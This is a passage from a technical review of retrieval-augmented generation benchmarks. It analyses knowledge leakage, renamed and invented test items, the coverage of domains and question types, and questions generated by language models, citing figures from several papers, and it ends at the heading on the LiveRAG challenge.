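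That protection has worn off over time, a process called benchmark ageing. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B reaches an F1 above 26% on MuSiQue without any documents. Newer models don't always score higher, however. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had almost the same closed-book scores on all three sets as its predecessor, Qwen2.5-32B.

Closed-book accuracy can overstate how much a model has memorised, because some correct answers are guesses. Almost a third of 2WikiMultihopQA's questions have a yes or no answer, so a model would get about 16% of all the questions right by guessing those at random.

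A closed-book score can also understate what a model remembers, because some models decline to answer when unsure. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) first tested a model without documents using its ordinary prompt, and the results suggested no leakage. When the model had to give its best guess, it scored 0.67 on HotpotQA questions. Its best guesses were almost always wrong on LOONG, a long-document benchmark with questions about financial figures, so it did lack those answers. Closed-book tests therefore need a prompt that requires the model to answer.

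### How much room is left for retrieval?

Liu and colleagues propose two measures of a benchmark for a given model. If *C* is closed-book accuracy and *G* is gold-context accuracy, then

$$\text{leakage error} = C, \qquad \text{answerability accuracy} = G - C$$

A good benchmark has a low leakage error and a high answerability accuracy. On a sample of 100 QASC questions, GPT-5 scored 0.750 without documents and 0.930 with the reference context. The answerability accuracy is the difference, 0.180, so perfect retrieval would have raised the score by 18 percentage points.

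A simple model shows what this does to a comparison of retrievers. Suppose a retriever finds the reference context for a share *h* of the questions, whether or not the model knows the answer, and that a failed search leaves the model's closed-book answer unchanged. Then

$$\text{score} = C + h\,(G - C)$$

GPT-5 would score 85.8% on QASC with a retriever that succeeds on 60% of questions, and 89.4% with one that succeeds on 80%. A 20-point gap in retrieval therefore becomes a 3.6-point gap in the final score, or about four questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests on these questions, all four retrieval methods scored between 91% and 94%. A small *G* − *C* may also be why retrieval seems to add little in some fields.

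*G* isn't a strict ceiling, though. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 scored 83.8% with the reference context and 86.5% with passages retrieved by HippoRAG, one of the four methods. Retrieved passages can contain useful facts that the reference context lacks, and the difference is only two answers out of 74.

### Keeping the question and changing the names

To reduce leakage, Liu and colleagues built SeedRG, a pipeline that rewrites existing benchmark items to be about invented people and things. GPT-4o-mini generated the new items in four steps.

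1. The pipeline extracts a reasoning graph from the question, which records the chain of entities and relations leading to the answer. It makes a similar graph of the facts in the context.
2. For each entity, the model proposes a replacement of the same type that other models are unlikely to know, such as one composer for another. The pipeline then makes the same substitutions in the question, the answer and the context.
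3. The pipeline extracts the graphs again and discards the item if their structure has changed.
4. A model tries to answer the new question three times without the context. If any reply contains the answer, the pipeline rejects the item and tries other names.

For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh. The pipeline can produce a fresh set whenever models have learned the old one. Asking a model to write new items from scratch worked less well. Even when told to avoid known facts, it produced questions about famous subjects such as the film *Pan's Labyrinth*, and models answered 18% to 53% of them from memory.

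The table shows how closed-book and gold-context accuracy changed. Liu and colleagues call the second set 2WikiMultihopQA in their text but WikiHop, a different dataset, in their tables.

| Set | Model | Closed-book, old | Closed-book, new | Relative fall | Gold-context, old | Gold-context, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 97% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 71% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
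| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 87% | 81.1% | 51.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 67% | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 5.7% | 86% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 81% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 17.0% | 79% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
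| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 16.0% | 79% | 98.0% | 92.0% |

Leakage fell a great deal, but not always by the 78% or more that the abstract claims. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell by 71% and 67% on the two multi-hop sets. QASC's new scores may contain hardly any leakage, because its questions have eight options and guessing alone would score 12.5% if the new versions kept all eight.

### Are the new questions as hard as the old ones?

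According to the abstract, SeedRG also preserves the difficulty of the reasoning, but accuracy with the reference context supplied fell in all nine comparisons. The largest fall was GPT-5's on HotpotQA, from 83.8% to 43.2%.

Being unable to answer from memory explains part of this fall. Suppose that GPT-5 can work out the answer from the context for 43.2% of such questions and, independently, remembers the answer to 50% of the originals. It would then get 1 − 0.568 × 0.5 = 71.6% of the originals right, 12 points below its actual score. The same calculation for 2WikiMultihopQA gives 84.1%, close to GPT-5's actual 82.9%, so there the inability to answer from memory could account for the whole fall.

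More careful studies suggest that unfamiliar names also make a text harder to follow, but only slightly. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles into templates with 12 questions each, and generated ten fictional versions of every template. People wrote or checked rules that kept the texts coherent, for example that the injured and the dead must still add up to the number of casualties. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed corrections, and the work took about 200 hours. With the document supplied, nine models scored 1.3 to 5.3 points lower overall on the fictional versions. The loss was 6.5 to 8.1 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers.

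Gu and colleagues generated two parallel collections of documents from the same facts, one with real names and one with invented names. When models received the right documents along with some distractors, they did equally well or better with the invented names, so having to rely on the documents instead of memory did not hurt their performance.

A 40-point fall is far outside this range, so some of SeedRG's substitutions may have damaged the items. If a passage keeps an old name in one place and uses the new one in another, the chain of reasoning breaks. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half of the names and numbers, and somewhat higher when they replaced all of them. They attribute this to conflicts between the text and what the model knows about the names that remain.

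As evidence for their claim, Liu and colleagues report that the graphs of the new items differ from those of the originals by less than 5% in measures such as the number of nodes. They also found that rewriting a new item's context from its graph left accuracy about the same, while rewiring the graph lowered it. But this second test compares altered items only with each other, so it can't show that they are as hard as the originals.

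### Do the new questions separate retrieval methods better?

Liu and colleagues compared four retrieval methods on the old and new items. SemanticRAG is an ordinary dense retriever. HippoRAG and GraphRAG first build a graph of the facts in the corpus, and OGRAG organises documents using categories defined by experts. The table gives the gap between the best and the worst method, in percentage points.

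| Model | HotpotQA, old | HotpotQA, new | 2WikiMultihopQA, old | 2WikiMultihopQA, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The new items separated the methods better on HotpotQA, most clearly with GPT-5. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the old items separated them better with all three models, despite their higher leakage. The paper's statement that all the methods score within 3% of each other on the original HotpotQA is true only for GPT-5.

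The paper also says that HippoRAG consistently beats OGRAG and GraphRAG on the new items, and that the old items can't show this. Its results contradict both claims. On the old versions of the two multi-hop sets, HippoRAG beat both rivals with every model. On the new items, it tied with GraphRAG on HotpotQA and lost to OGRAG on QASC when Claude wrote the answers.

Even the 17.6-point gap on HotpotQA is a difference of only 13 answers out of 74. Liu and colleagues generated the 2WikiMultihopQA items four times and found the same best and worst methods each time. This shows that the choice of new names matters little, but all four versions came from the same 70 questions, so the result may not hold for other 2WikiMultihopQA questions.

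Leakage can also help the retriever, particularly one that uses a language model. Gu and colleagues used HippoRAG 2, which builds its index with GPT-5-mini, and it found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. Without documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 on questions with real names and about 0 with invented ones. A single round of retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. A system's results on Wikipedia may therefore overestimate how well it would search a company's files, even if its generator relies entirely on the retrieved text.

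### Keeping the names and changing the facts

Fang and colleagues keep the question but change the evidence so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Their program uses a strong model to find the passage that supports the answer, then writes several contradictory versions and keeps the one that conflicts most with the model's existing knowledge. In their example, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". They rewrote 61% of the MuSiQue items, 71% of HotpotQA and 81% of 2WikiMultihopQA, and most models' scores fell.

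This method takes little effort and works on any existing benchmark, but it changes what the benchmark measures. The model has to answer from a document that contradicts what it learned in training, and rejecting that document might be reasonable. Fang and colleagues also found that models scored higher when the program chose a random new answer instead of the most contradictory one. Part of the drop in scores therefore comes from the strength of the contradiction and can't be counted as leakage.

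### Invented documents

Documents about events that never happened avoid this conflict. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose workers wrote 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, on 17 topics such as local politics, company policies and regional folklore. Other workers wrote five questions per document after reading only a summary of it. About 20% of the questions had no answer in the full text.

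In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues tested models with and without documents. Without documents, the models did poorly on RepLiQA but almost as well on TriviaQA as they did with them, and the two GPT models did slightly better on TriviaQA. Larger models did better on TriviaQA, but not consistently on RepLiQA, where GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o. That last finding may not hold for newer models, since the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS scored 2.6 points higher than the 20-billion version on the fictional documents of Tighidet and colleagues.

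The main cost is labour. Writing and annotating each document took between an hour and an hour and a half, and the workers together earned 620 rupees for it. That comes to about 11 million rupees for the whole set, excluding the company's own charges.

Invented documents can also end up in training data once they are public. Monteiro and colleagues therefore divided the set into five parts and released them between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first part as possibly leaked before its release because they had sent it to commercial models for testing. All five parts are now public, so the training data of any model trained since June 2025 may include the whole set.

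### Recent documents on specialised subjects

Real documents are cheaper, and a model can't have memorised those written after its training ended. In *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues used 672 questions that programmers asked on Stack Overflow between January 2023 and June 2024. The questions cover five fast-changing subjects, including the game engine Godot and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. The corpus is code and documentation from public repositories. GPT-4o broke each accepted answer into nuggets and judged which passages supported them, which cost about $270 for all five subjects. Thakur and colleagues estimate that human annotators would have cost $19,000 to $20,000.

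Although the questions are recent, GPT-4.1 covered 56% to 65% of the nuggets without any documents. It covered 65% to 71% with passages found by searching for the nuggets. The room for retrieval to improve coverage was therefore only 2 to 11 points, depending on the subject, which is less than GPT-5 had on the original QASC. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts nuggets and the other counts correct answers. The passages also came from a search, so they may have lacked some of the necessary facts.

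Training dates may explain some of the high closed-book coverage. GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024 and covers the whole period in which people asked the questions, while GPT-4o's ends in October 2023. Without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 3 to 6 points higher than GPT-4o on all five subjects, and Thakur and colleagues suspect this is because of the later training date. But GPT-4.1 may simply be better at programming, since many of the questions include code and error messages from which a capable model can work out the fault without having seen the answer.

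Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, because both websites are public. Benchmark builders have to keep collecting new questions, and each update makes old and new scores harder to compare. The method also works only for subjects with an active forum, good documentation and people who ask about both.

### Removing the questions that models already answer

The simplest remedy is to ask models every question without the documents and delete the ones they get right. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) did this with 1,604 questions about 24 long, program-generated case files on criminal, medical and financial themes. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted every question, and the team removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

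The case files are fictional, so the models can't have memorised them and must have guessed the 190 answers or inferred them from the wording. Some of these questions may have been good ones, because models can guess correctly by chance. If three models guess at random on a question with six options, at least two will be right 7.4% of the time, although in this test the models could also decline to answer.

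Filtering also ties the benchmark to the models that did the filtering. Suppose three models each know the answers to 30% of the questions, independently of one another. The two-out-of-three rule then removes 21.6% of the questions. On those that remain, each of the three models has a closed-book accuracy of

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.216} = 18.8\%$$

A fourth model that knows just as much but took no part in the filtering would still score 30%. It would appear better than the others, or appear to have a better retriever, only because the filtering had not removed the questions it knew. In practice, this advantage is smaller because models know many of the same facts.

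After filtering, GPT-5.1 answered 4.1% of RECON's remaining questions without the case files. Moharir and colleagues say that the closed-book scores of the three models used for filtering are too low, because the remaining questions are ones these models mostly failed. A model not used for filtering would give a fairer estimate of leakage.

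## Which domains and question types are covered?

A benchmark may cover only a narrow range of subjects and questions even if no model has memorised its answers. A domain is a subject area with its documents, such as contracts or medical abstracts. A question type describes what the answer requires, such as finding one fact or summarising a procedure. A benchmark can measure a system's performance only on combinations of domain and question type for which it has enough items. Most published tests of retrieval-augmented generation cover only a few combinations, mainly factual questions about English Wikipedia.

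### Which datasets researchers use

Brehme and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on evaluating these systems for their 2025 survey and found 87 datasets. The datasets include legal, medical and energy questions, but HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO were the most common. The survey sorts questions into five categories: short answers, long answers, multi-hop questions, faulty contexts and misleading contexts. The categories overlap, and HotpotQA falls into several, because the first two are defined by the answer, the third by the evidence and the last two by the context.

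In *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025) counted how many of 128 highly cited studies published between 2020 and May 2025 used each dataset. The table shows some of their counts.

| Dataset | Studies | Share of 128 | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27 | 21% | Wikipedia |
| HotpotQA | 26 | 20% | Wikipedia |
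| TriviaQA | 18 | 14% | Wikipedia and other web pages |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 11 | 9% | Wikipedia |
| MuSiQue | 9 | 7% | Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | 8 | 6% | web pages |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 2% | biomedical abstracts |
| QASPER | 3 | 2% | research papers |

The ten most common datasets account for 130 uses, and six of them, all drawn from Wikipedia, account for 89 of those. Two of these six are FEVER, which tests fact-checking, and Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of dialogues. Another 19 studies used Wikipedia itself as a corpus. The review included only papers with at least 30 citations, or 15 for papers from 2025, which favours established datasets over recent ones.

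Papers from 2026 suggest that the pattern has lasted. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) compares search systems on six "widely used" sets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. It also trains some of its systems on questions from two of them. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) lists Wikipedia as the domain of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER in a table of standard benchmarks that also includes a multi-domain set and a financial one.

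Other kinds of input are rare. Brown and colleagues classified six of the 128 studies (4.7%) as mainly about multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, and another six as mainly about conversation. Only two were mainly about finance, where many answers are in tables. These figures slightly understate the coverage because each study was assigned only one main domain. The review also excluded publications in languages other than English, so it can't show how common benchmarks in other languages are. None of the six sets in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* includes unanswerable questions, at least in their usual versions.

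### Collections built for breadth

Several teams have tried to cover more domains or question types in one benchmark. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) combines 12 older datasets from five domains. It is meant to test automatic evaluation frameworks, so each of its roughly 100,000 items contains a question, its documents and an answer written by a language model. GPT-4 labelled which parts of the documents were relevant and whether the documents supported the answer.

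Of RAGBench's five domains, finance supplies about 48% of the items, biomedical research 28%, general knowledge 16%, customer support 5% and legal contracts 2.5%. The abstract presents RAGBench as particularly relevant to industry because it draws on material such as user manuals. The benchmark uses two user manuals, one for a Jeep and one for a television, which together supply about 3% of the items.

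Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) built *RobustQA* because existing open-domain datasets consisted mainly of Wikipedia text. They started largely from retrieval datasets, which had questions and relevant documents, and had annotators add reference answers. *RobustQA* covers eight domains, each with its own corpus. According to *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization* (2024), web search has 31,760 of the 47,932 test questions (66%) and science has 1,426 (3%). A system that improved by 10 points on science alone would gain only 0.3 points on the average over all questions.

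The biomedical corpus is also about 270 times as large as the finance corpus, with 15.6 million documents compared with 57,638. If a system does worse on biomedicine, the cause may be the subject or the larger number of irrelevant documents.

CRAG, which Meta released in 2024, has more question types. Its 4,409 questions cover five domains (finance, sports, music, films and an open category) and eight types, including comparisons, multi-hop questions and questions with a false premise. That is an average of 110 questions for each combination of domain and type, and a score of 50% on 110 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The search task is small. *URAG* (2026), which reuses CRAG, describes the task as retrieving from an average of five long documents per question.

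Dividing a benchmark by both domain and question type can leave some combinations with almost no questions. *WildGraphBench* (2026) has 1,197 questions in 12 domains and three types (single-fact, multi-fact and summary). The largest combination, single-fact questions about culture, has 86. History and mathematics have only one multi-fact question each, and nature has none.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) groups its questions by the skill required and tests only the generator. Three native Japanese speakers, with help from GPT-5, wrote questions about invented companies, products and people, and each question comes with at least eight documents. The benchmark has 54 answerable questions in four categories: integrating several documents, reasoning, logic (such as recognising that earphones are electronic devices) and reading tables. A fifth category, abstention, tests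 whether a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off. Of its 60 items, 54 are the answerable questions with the evidence removed.

Most of the answerable questions are in the logic and table categories. The published scores imply 31 questions for tables, 30 for logic, 23 for reasoning and 12 for integration, so a single answer changes the integration score by about eight points. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is small and unbalanced.

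GPT-5 also translated the questions into English, so the two languages can be compared on the same items. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined to answer 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 of the same 54 in English. The translation may have made some questions less clear, but a gap this large shows that a result in one language may not hold in another.

| Collection | Domains | Question types | Items | Largest and smallest groups |
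|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGBench | 5 | not labelled | about 100,000 | finance 48%, legal 2.5% |
| RobustQA | 8 | short answers only | 47,932 | web search 66%, science 3% |
| CRAG | 5 | 8 | 4,409 | 110 per cell on average |
| WildGraphBench | 12 | 3 | 1,197 | 86 and 0 per cell |
| LIT-RAGBench | invented business settings | 5 | 114 | abstention 60, integration 12 |

### What a collection inherits from older datasets

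Combining existing datasets takes much less work than writing new questions, but the items keep the properties they had in the original sets. RAGBench's HotpotQA questions were difficult for a 2018 model, and current models have memorised some of the answers. Its MS MARCO questions come from Bing's search logs. A program derived the PubMedQA questions, about a quarter of all the items, from the titles of research articles. Experts wrote the questions about contracts, a language model wrote those about the Jeep, and users of IBM's technical forums asked those about IBM products.

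A difference in scores between two RAGBench domains can have causes unrelated to the subject. Each contract question comes with a single document of up to 11,000 tokens, so there is nothing to retrieve. Each MS MARCO question comes with ten passages of about 94 tokens. If a system scores higher on one of these, the reason may be the text length, the number of documents or how people wrote the questions.

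Later papers inherit the same properties when they use a collection to show that a method works widely. *Corpus2Skill* (2026) develops its method on a customer-support set, then tests how well it generalises on ten subsets that it attributes to RAGBench, all in English. One of the ten, CLAPNQ, consists of questions from Natural Questions and isn't listed by Friel and colleagues. The test covers five domains but adds no new questions to those other researchers already use.

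Older datasets also tend to combine one domain with one question type. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) reports that MuSiQue consists entirely of reasoning questions and that over 90% of QuALITY's questions are factual. If a system does worse on MuSiQue than on QuALITY, a researcher can't tell whether Wikipedia or multi-step reasoning is the cause. *RAGRouter-Bench* generates questions for four corpora (Wikipedia, literature, law and medicine) so that each has all three question types. Of the 7,727 questions, 53% require reasoning, 30% are factual and 17% ask for a summary. Researchers can therefore compare domains using the same question type, although the generated questions may differ from the older ones in other ways.

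The mix of documents in a benchmark's corpus can also be a poor guide to what its questions cover. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, the internal wiki supplies 1.0% of the documents but appears among the reference contexts for 24% of the questions that have any. The task tracker supplies 1.2% of the documents and appears for 21% of those questions. This imbalance may be realistic, since employees often look things up in a wiki.

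### Four types of question in "Know Your RAG"

The most direct study of question types comes from IBM. Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your RAG*, classified items from six public datasets and then measured retrieval separately for each type. Their labels describe how a context answers a question:

- **Single fact:** the context states the answer, which is one piece of information and can't be partly right. An example is a sensor's supply voltage, given in a table.
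- **Summary:** the context states the answer, but it has several parts, so a shorter answer is incomplete and still partly right. An example is the key findings of a paper.
- **Reasoning:** the context doesn't state the answer, but a reader can infer it. An example is whether a company's electricity use rose over five years.
- **Unanswerable:** the context neither states nor implies the answer.

CRAG classifies the question alone, whereas the IBM scheme can label the same question differently depending on its context. This makes the IBM scheme suitable for testing retrieval, where the system has to find a particular passage.

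Four people labelled the same 100 items from each dataset, and the majority label was used. Agreement between one annotator and the majority of the others, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 to 0.69. Two language models were tested on the same task. Llama 2's agreement with the human majority was 67% to 71% lower than a human annotator's, but Llama 3's was only 9% to 16% lower. The team therefore used Llama 3 to label about 35,600 items.

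| Dataset | Single fact | Summary | Reasoning | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.9% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 53.4% |
| MS MARCO | 41.8% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Natural Questions | 68.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| NewsQA | 83.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| PubMedQA | 15.8% | 9.9% | 53.9% | 20.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 27.1% |

Some of these figures reflect how the team prepared the data. More than half of the HotpotQA items are "unanswerable" because the team used a version that pairs each question with only one passage, and most questions need two.

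The labeller, Llama 3, was also biased towards "single fact" when the parts of an answer appeared next to each other in the text. "What devices use a USB cable?" is a summary question, because an answer naming only some of the devices would be partly right, but Llama 3 called it a single-fact question if one sentence listed them all. The table therefore probably overstates the share of single-fact questions.

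### How the best retriever changes with the type of question

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues next tested retrieval that mixes word matching with vector search. A weight controls the mix, from 0 for vector search alone to 1 for word matching alone. They tried six weights for each dataset and label, and measured recall@5. The table shows three of the datasets, and its "all" rows include the unanswerable questions.

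| Dataset | Questions | Vector search alone | Word matching alone | Best mix | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | all | 77.6% | 83.1% | 87.1% | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | single fact | 81.8% | 85.2% | 89.3% | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | summary | 83.4% | 75.1% | 83.4% | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reasoning | 75.7% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 0.10 |
| NewsQA | all | 24.9% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| NewsQA | single fact | 26.2% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 0.50 |
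| NewsQA | summary | 29.4% | 43.3% | 46.5% | 0.20 |
| NewsQA | reasoning | 19.4% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | all | 75.2% | 71.9% | 80.4% | 0.10 |
| MS MARCO | single fact | 79.0% | 77.0% | 83.5% | 0.05 |
| MS MARCO | summary | 77.7% | 69.6% | 82.0% | 0.05 |
| MS MARCO | reasoning | 70.8% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 0.20 |

Retrieval was usually easiest for single-fact questions and hardest for reasoning questions. On NewsQA, the best recall for single-fact questions was 42% higher, in relative terms, than for reasoning questions. Questions about a stated fact tend to share words with their context, but those that need an inference may share few.

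The best weight changed with the label in all three datasets. A developer who tuned the weight on all of MS MARCO would choose 0.10, which isn't the best value for any of the three types. The published tables give recall only for the two extremes and the best weight, so they don't show how much recall this choice would lose, and the loss may be small.

The paper's other main example is doubtful. It states that PubMedQA as a whole works best with a weight of 0.05, while its single-fact questions work best with vector search alone. But in the same row, vector search alone reaches 94.9% on the whole dataset, compared with 93.5% for the supposedly best mix. Several rows in the paper's extra tests, which rerank the results, have the same problem.

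Both embedding models were small, and larger ones may need less help from word matching. Some samples also contain few questions of a given type. HotpotQA has only about ten summary questions, so its perfect recall on them means little, and the SQuAD 2.0 sample has about 150 reasoning questions. The study measured only retrieval, so it is unclear whether the differences would carry over to the final answers.

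On SQuAD 2.0, word matching did better than vector search by 3.4 points on single-fact questions, but worse by more than 8 points on summary and reasoning questions. Word matching won overall because most of the questions are single-fact. A calculation with only the answerable questions shows that vector search would win if summary and reasoning questions made up more than about 29% of them, instead of 6%.

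### Why generated questions are mostly single-fact

The team also had Llama 3 write questions from the contexts of the same datasets, using a published prompt that many developers start from, and labelled 95% of the questions single-fact. A developer who tests a system on these questions will learn almost nothing about how it handles summaries or inferences.

The setup accounts for part of this result. The prompt explicitly requires a "factoid question" that a "specific, concise piece of factual information" can answer, and the labeller is the same model that was biased towards the single-fact label. The figure applies to that prompt and may not hold for language models in general. Human-written sets are not always better balanced. About 94% of the answerable questions in the NewsQA and SQuAD 2.0 samples are also single-fact. Other generators let the designer choose the mix of question types,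 but the designer then has to know what users ask.

### When a different mix reverses the order

An average score doesn't show the mix of questions behind it. In an invented example, an archive is choosing between two systems to answer questions about its Hallam ferry records. System A does better on single-fact questions, such as when the ferry last crossed, while System B does better on summary questions, such as why the ferry closed.

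| | Single-fact questions | Summary questions | Benchmark average (95% single-fact) | Average for the archive's users (50% single-fact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 65% |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 79.5% | 75% |

A leads B by 8 points on the benchmark but trails by 10 on the questions the archive's users ask. As with the unanswerable questions in LaRA, the overall lead is the average of the leads on each question type, weighted by that type's share of the questions. A leads by 10 points on single-fact questions and trails by 30 on summary questions, so the systems tie when a quarter of the questions ask for summaries. The archive can work this out without new test questions, using the score for each type and an estimate of its users' mix, which it could get by labelling a sample of their queries.

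The same reversal occurs in the real results of LIT-RAGBench. On the Japanese questions, GPT-5 scored 90.0% on abstention and o4-mini scored 78.3%, but o4-mini did better in each of the other four categories. Itai and colleagues define overall accuracy as the average of the five category scores, which would put o4-mini ahead by 87.7% to 86.2%. However, the 87.2% they report for GPT-5 matches an average weighted by the number of questions in each category, which gives abstention a weight of 38%. By that method, GPT-5 leads o4-mini by 87.2% to 85.3%. GPT-5's lead on abstention is only seven answers out of 60, so neither ranking is secure.

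If one system does better on every question type, it leads whatever the mix of types. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5-nano in all five Japanese categories, so reweighting those categories cannot reverse the order of the two models. This is a stronger result than a higher average, and readers can check for it when a paper publishes its scores by cell.

Reweighting relies on the assumption that a system does as well on users' questions of a given type as on the benchmark's questions of that type. This is plausible when both sets of questions come from similar documents, but much less so when the benchmark's summary questions are about Wikipedia articles and the users' are about ferry records, because settings tuned on one domain may not suit another.

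A benchmark result supports a claim about one cell, meaning one question type in one domain, such as "A beat B on single-fact questions about company reports". An average over cells supports a claim about users whose questions have the same mix as the benchmark, and few benchmark builders chose their mix to match any group of users. RAGBench, for example, is 48% finance because two of the datasets its builders could find were large finance datasets. Reweighting can correct for this only in cells that have scores, and WildGraphBench has none for multi-fact questions about nature.

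## Can questions written by a language model stand in for users' questions?

Existing benchmarks rarely match a builder's documents and users, and a system that isn't in use yet has no log of real questions. Many builders therefore have a language model write questions from their documents. These synthetic questions can show whether a system finds material throughout a corpus, but they are a poor guide to its performance with real users, who ask shorter questions about fewer topics and often want something the documents don't contain. Tests of whether synthetic questions rank competing systems in the right order have used small samples and given mixed results.

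### Why builders generate questions

Benchmark builders use questions written by language models mainly to save time and money. Writing and annotating one RepLiQA document took workers an hour or more. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) generated exam questions on seven subjects from a few Wikipedia pages, for under $2 and in less than five minutes per subject.

Generating questions quickly also helps reduce knowledge leakage, since a program can write questions about a document on the day it appears. Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025 and generated more than 150,000 questions from them. SeedRG also reduces leakage by replacing names in old items, but it can only produce variants of existing questions. Generating questions from documents works on any corpus, including a company's private files, and can cover documents that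 users may not ask about for months.

Twenty annotators checked about 2,000 of YourBench's model-written questions against their sources and judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable. Vendrow and colleagues found 26% of the questions in three older human-written sets unusable, so YourBench's questions aren't obviously worse, although the two teams used different criteria. The share of YourBench's questions that passed depended on which model wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions varied little.

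### How DataMorgana writes a question

A model given the same instructions for every document tends to write the same kind of question each time. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues found that 95% of the questions generated with one such prompt were single-fact. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that lets the benchmark's builder set the mix of question types.

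The builder defines several sets of categories in ordinary language and gives each category a percentage. For example, 25% of the questions might ask for a short fact and 75% for advice, with half coming from experts and half from novices. The default sets are:

| Set | Categories |
|---|---|
| Answer wanted | a short fact; an open-ended answer |
| Premise | none; the user first mentions something about their situation |
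| Phrasing | short natural question; longer natural question; short search query; long search query |
| Wording | close to the document's; far from it |
| User | expert; novice |

These allow 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, and a builder can add more sets. A health service might distinguish between patients, doctors and public health authorities. DataMorgana then produces one item at a time:

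1. It picks a document at random from the corpus.
2. It picks one category from each set, following the percentages.
3. It puts the document and the category descriptions into a prompt. The prompt requires a question that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the document, which should prevent incomplete questions like those in SQuAD. It also requires an answer that stays close to the document's wording and adds nothing to its claims.
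4. A language model writes the question and the answer.

An earlier preprint, *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025), includes a filter that the later description omits. The model writes three candidates, and the tool checks that each makes sense without the document, fits its categories and has an answer that the document supports. If several pass, the tool keeps one at random.

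Suppose the document is an encyclopedia article about the Hallam ferry, an invented example. A novice might type a short search query worded differently from the article, such as "hallam ferry what year closed". An expert might ask a longer question with a premise, such as "I'm writing a history of the county's rivers. Why did the Hallam ferry stop running so soon after the road bridge opened?"

Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with three other generators on four corpora, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write all the questions. One measure of repetition was the share of questions containing a four-word sequence that also appears elsewhere in the set. On Wikipedia articles it was 14% for DataMorgana and 53% for a single fixed prompt, and on coronavirus research papers it was 37% and 92%. DataMorgana's questions were more varied but scored lower on whether the document could answer them,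 at 0.82 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for the fixed prompt. These scores also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the questions.

The comparison doesn't measure how closely any generator's questions resemble real ones, so a varied set can still differ from what users ask.

### The LiveRAG challenge

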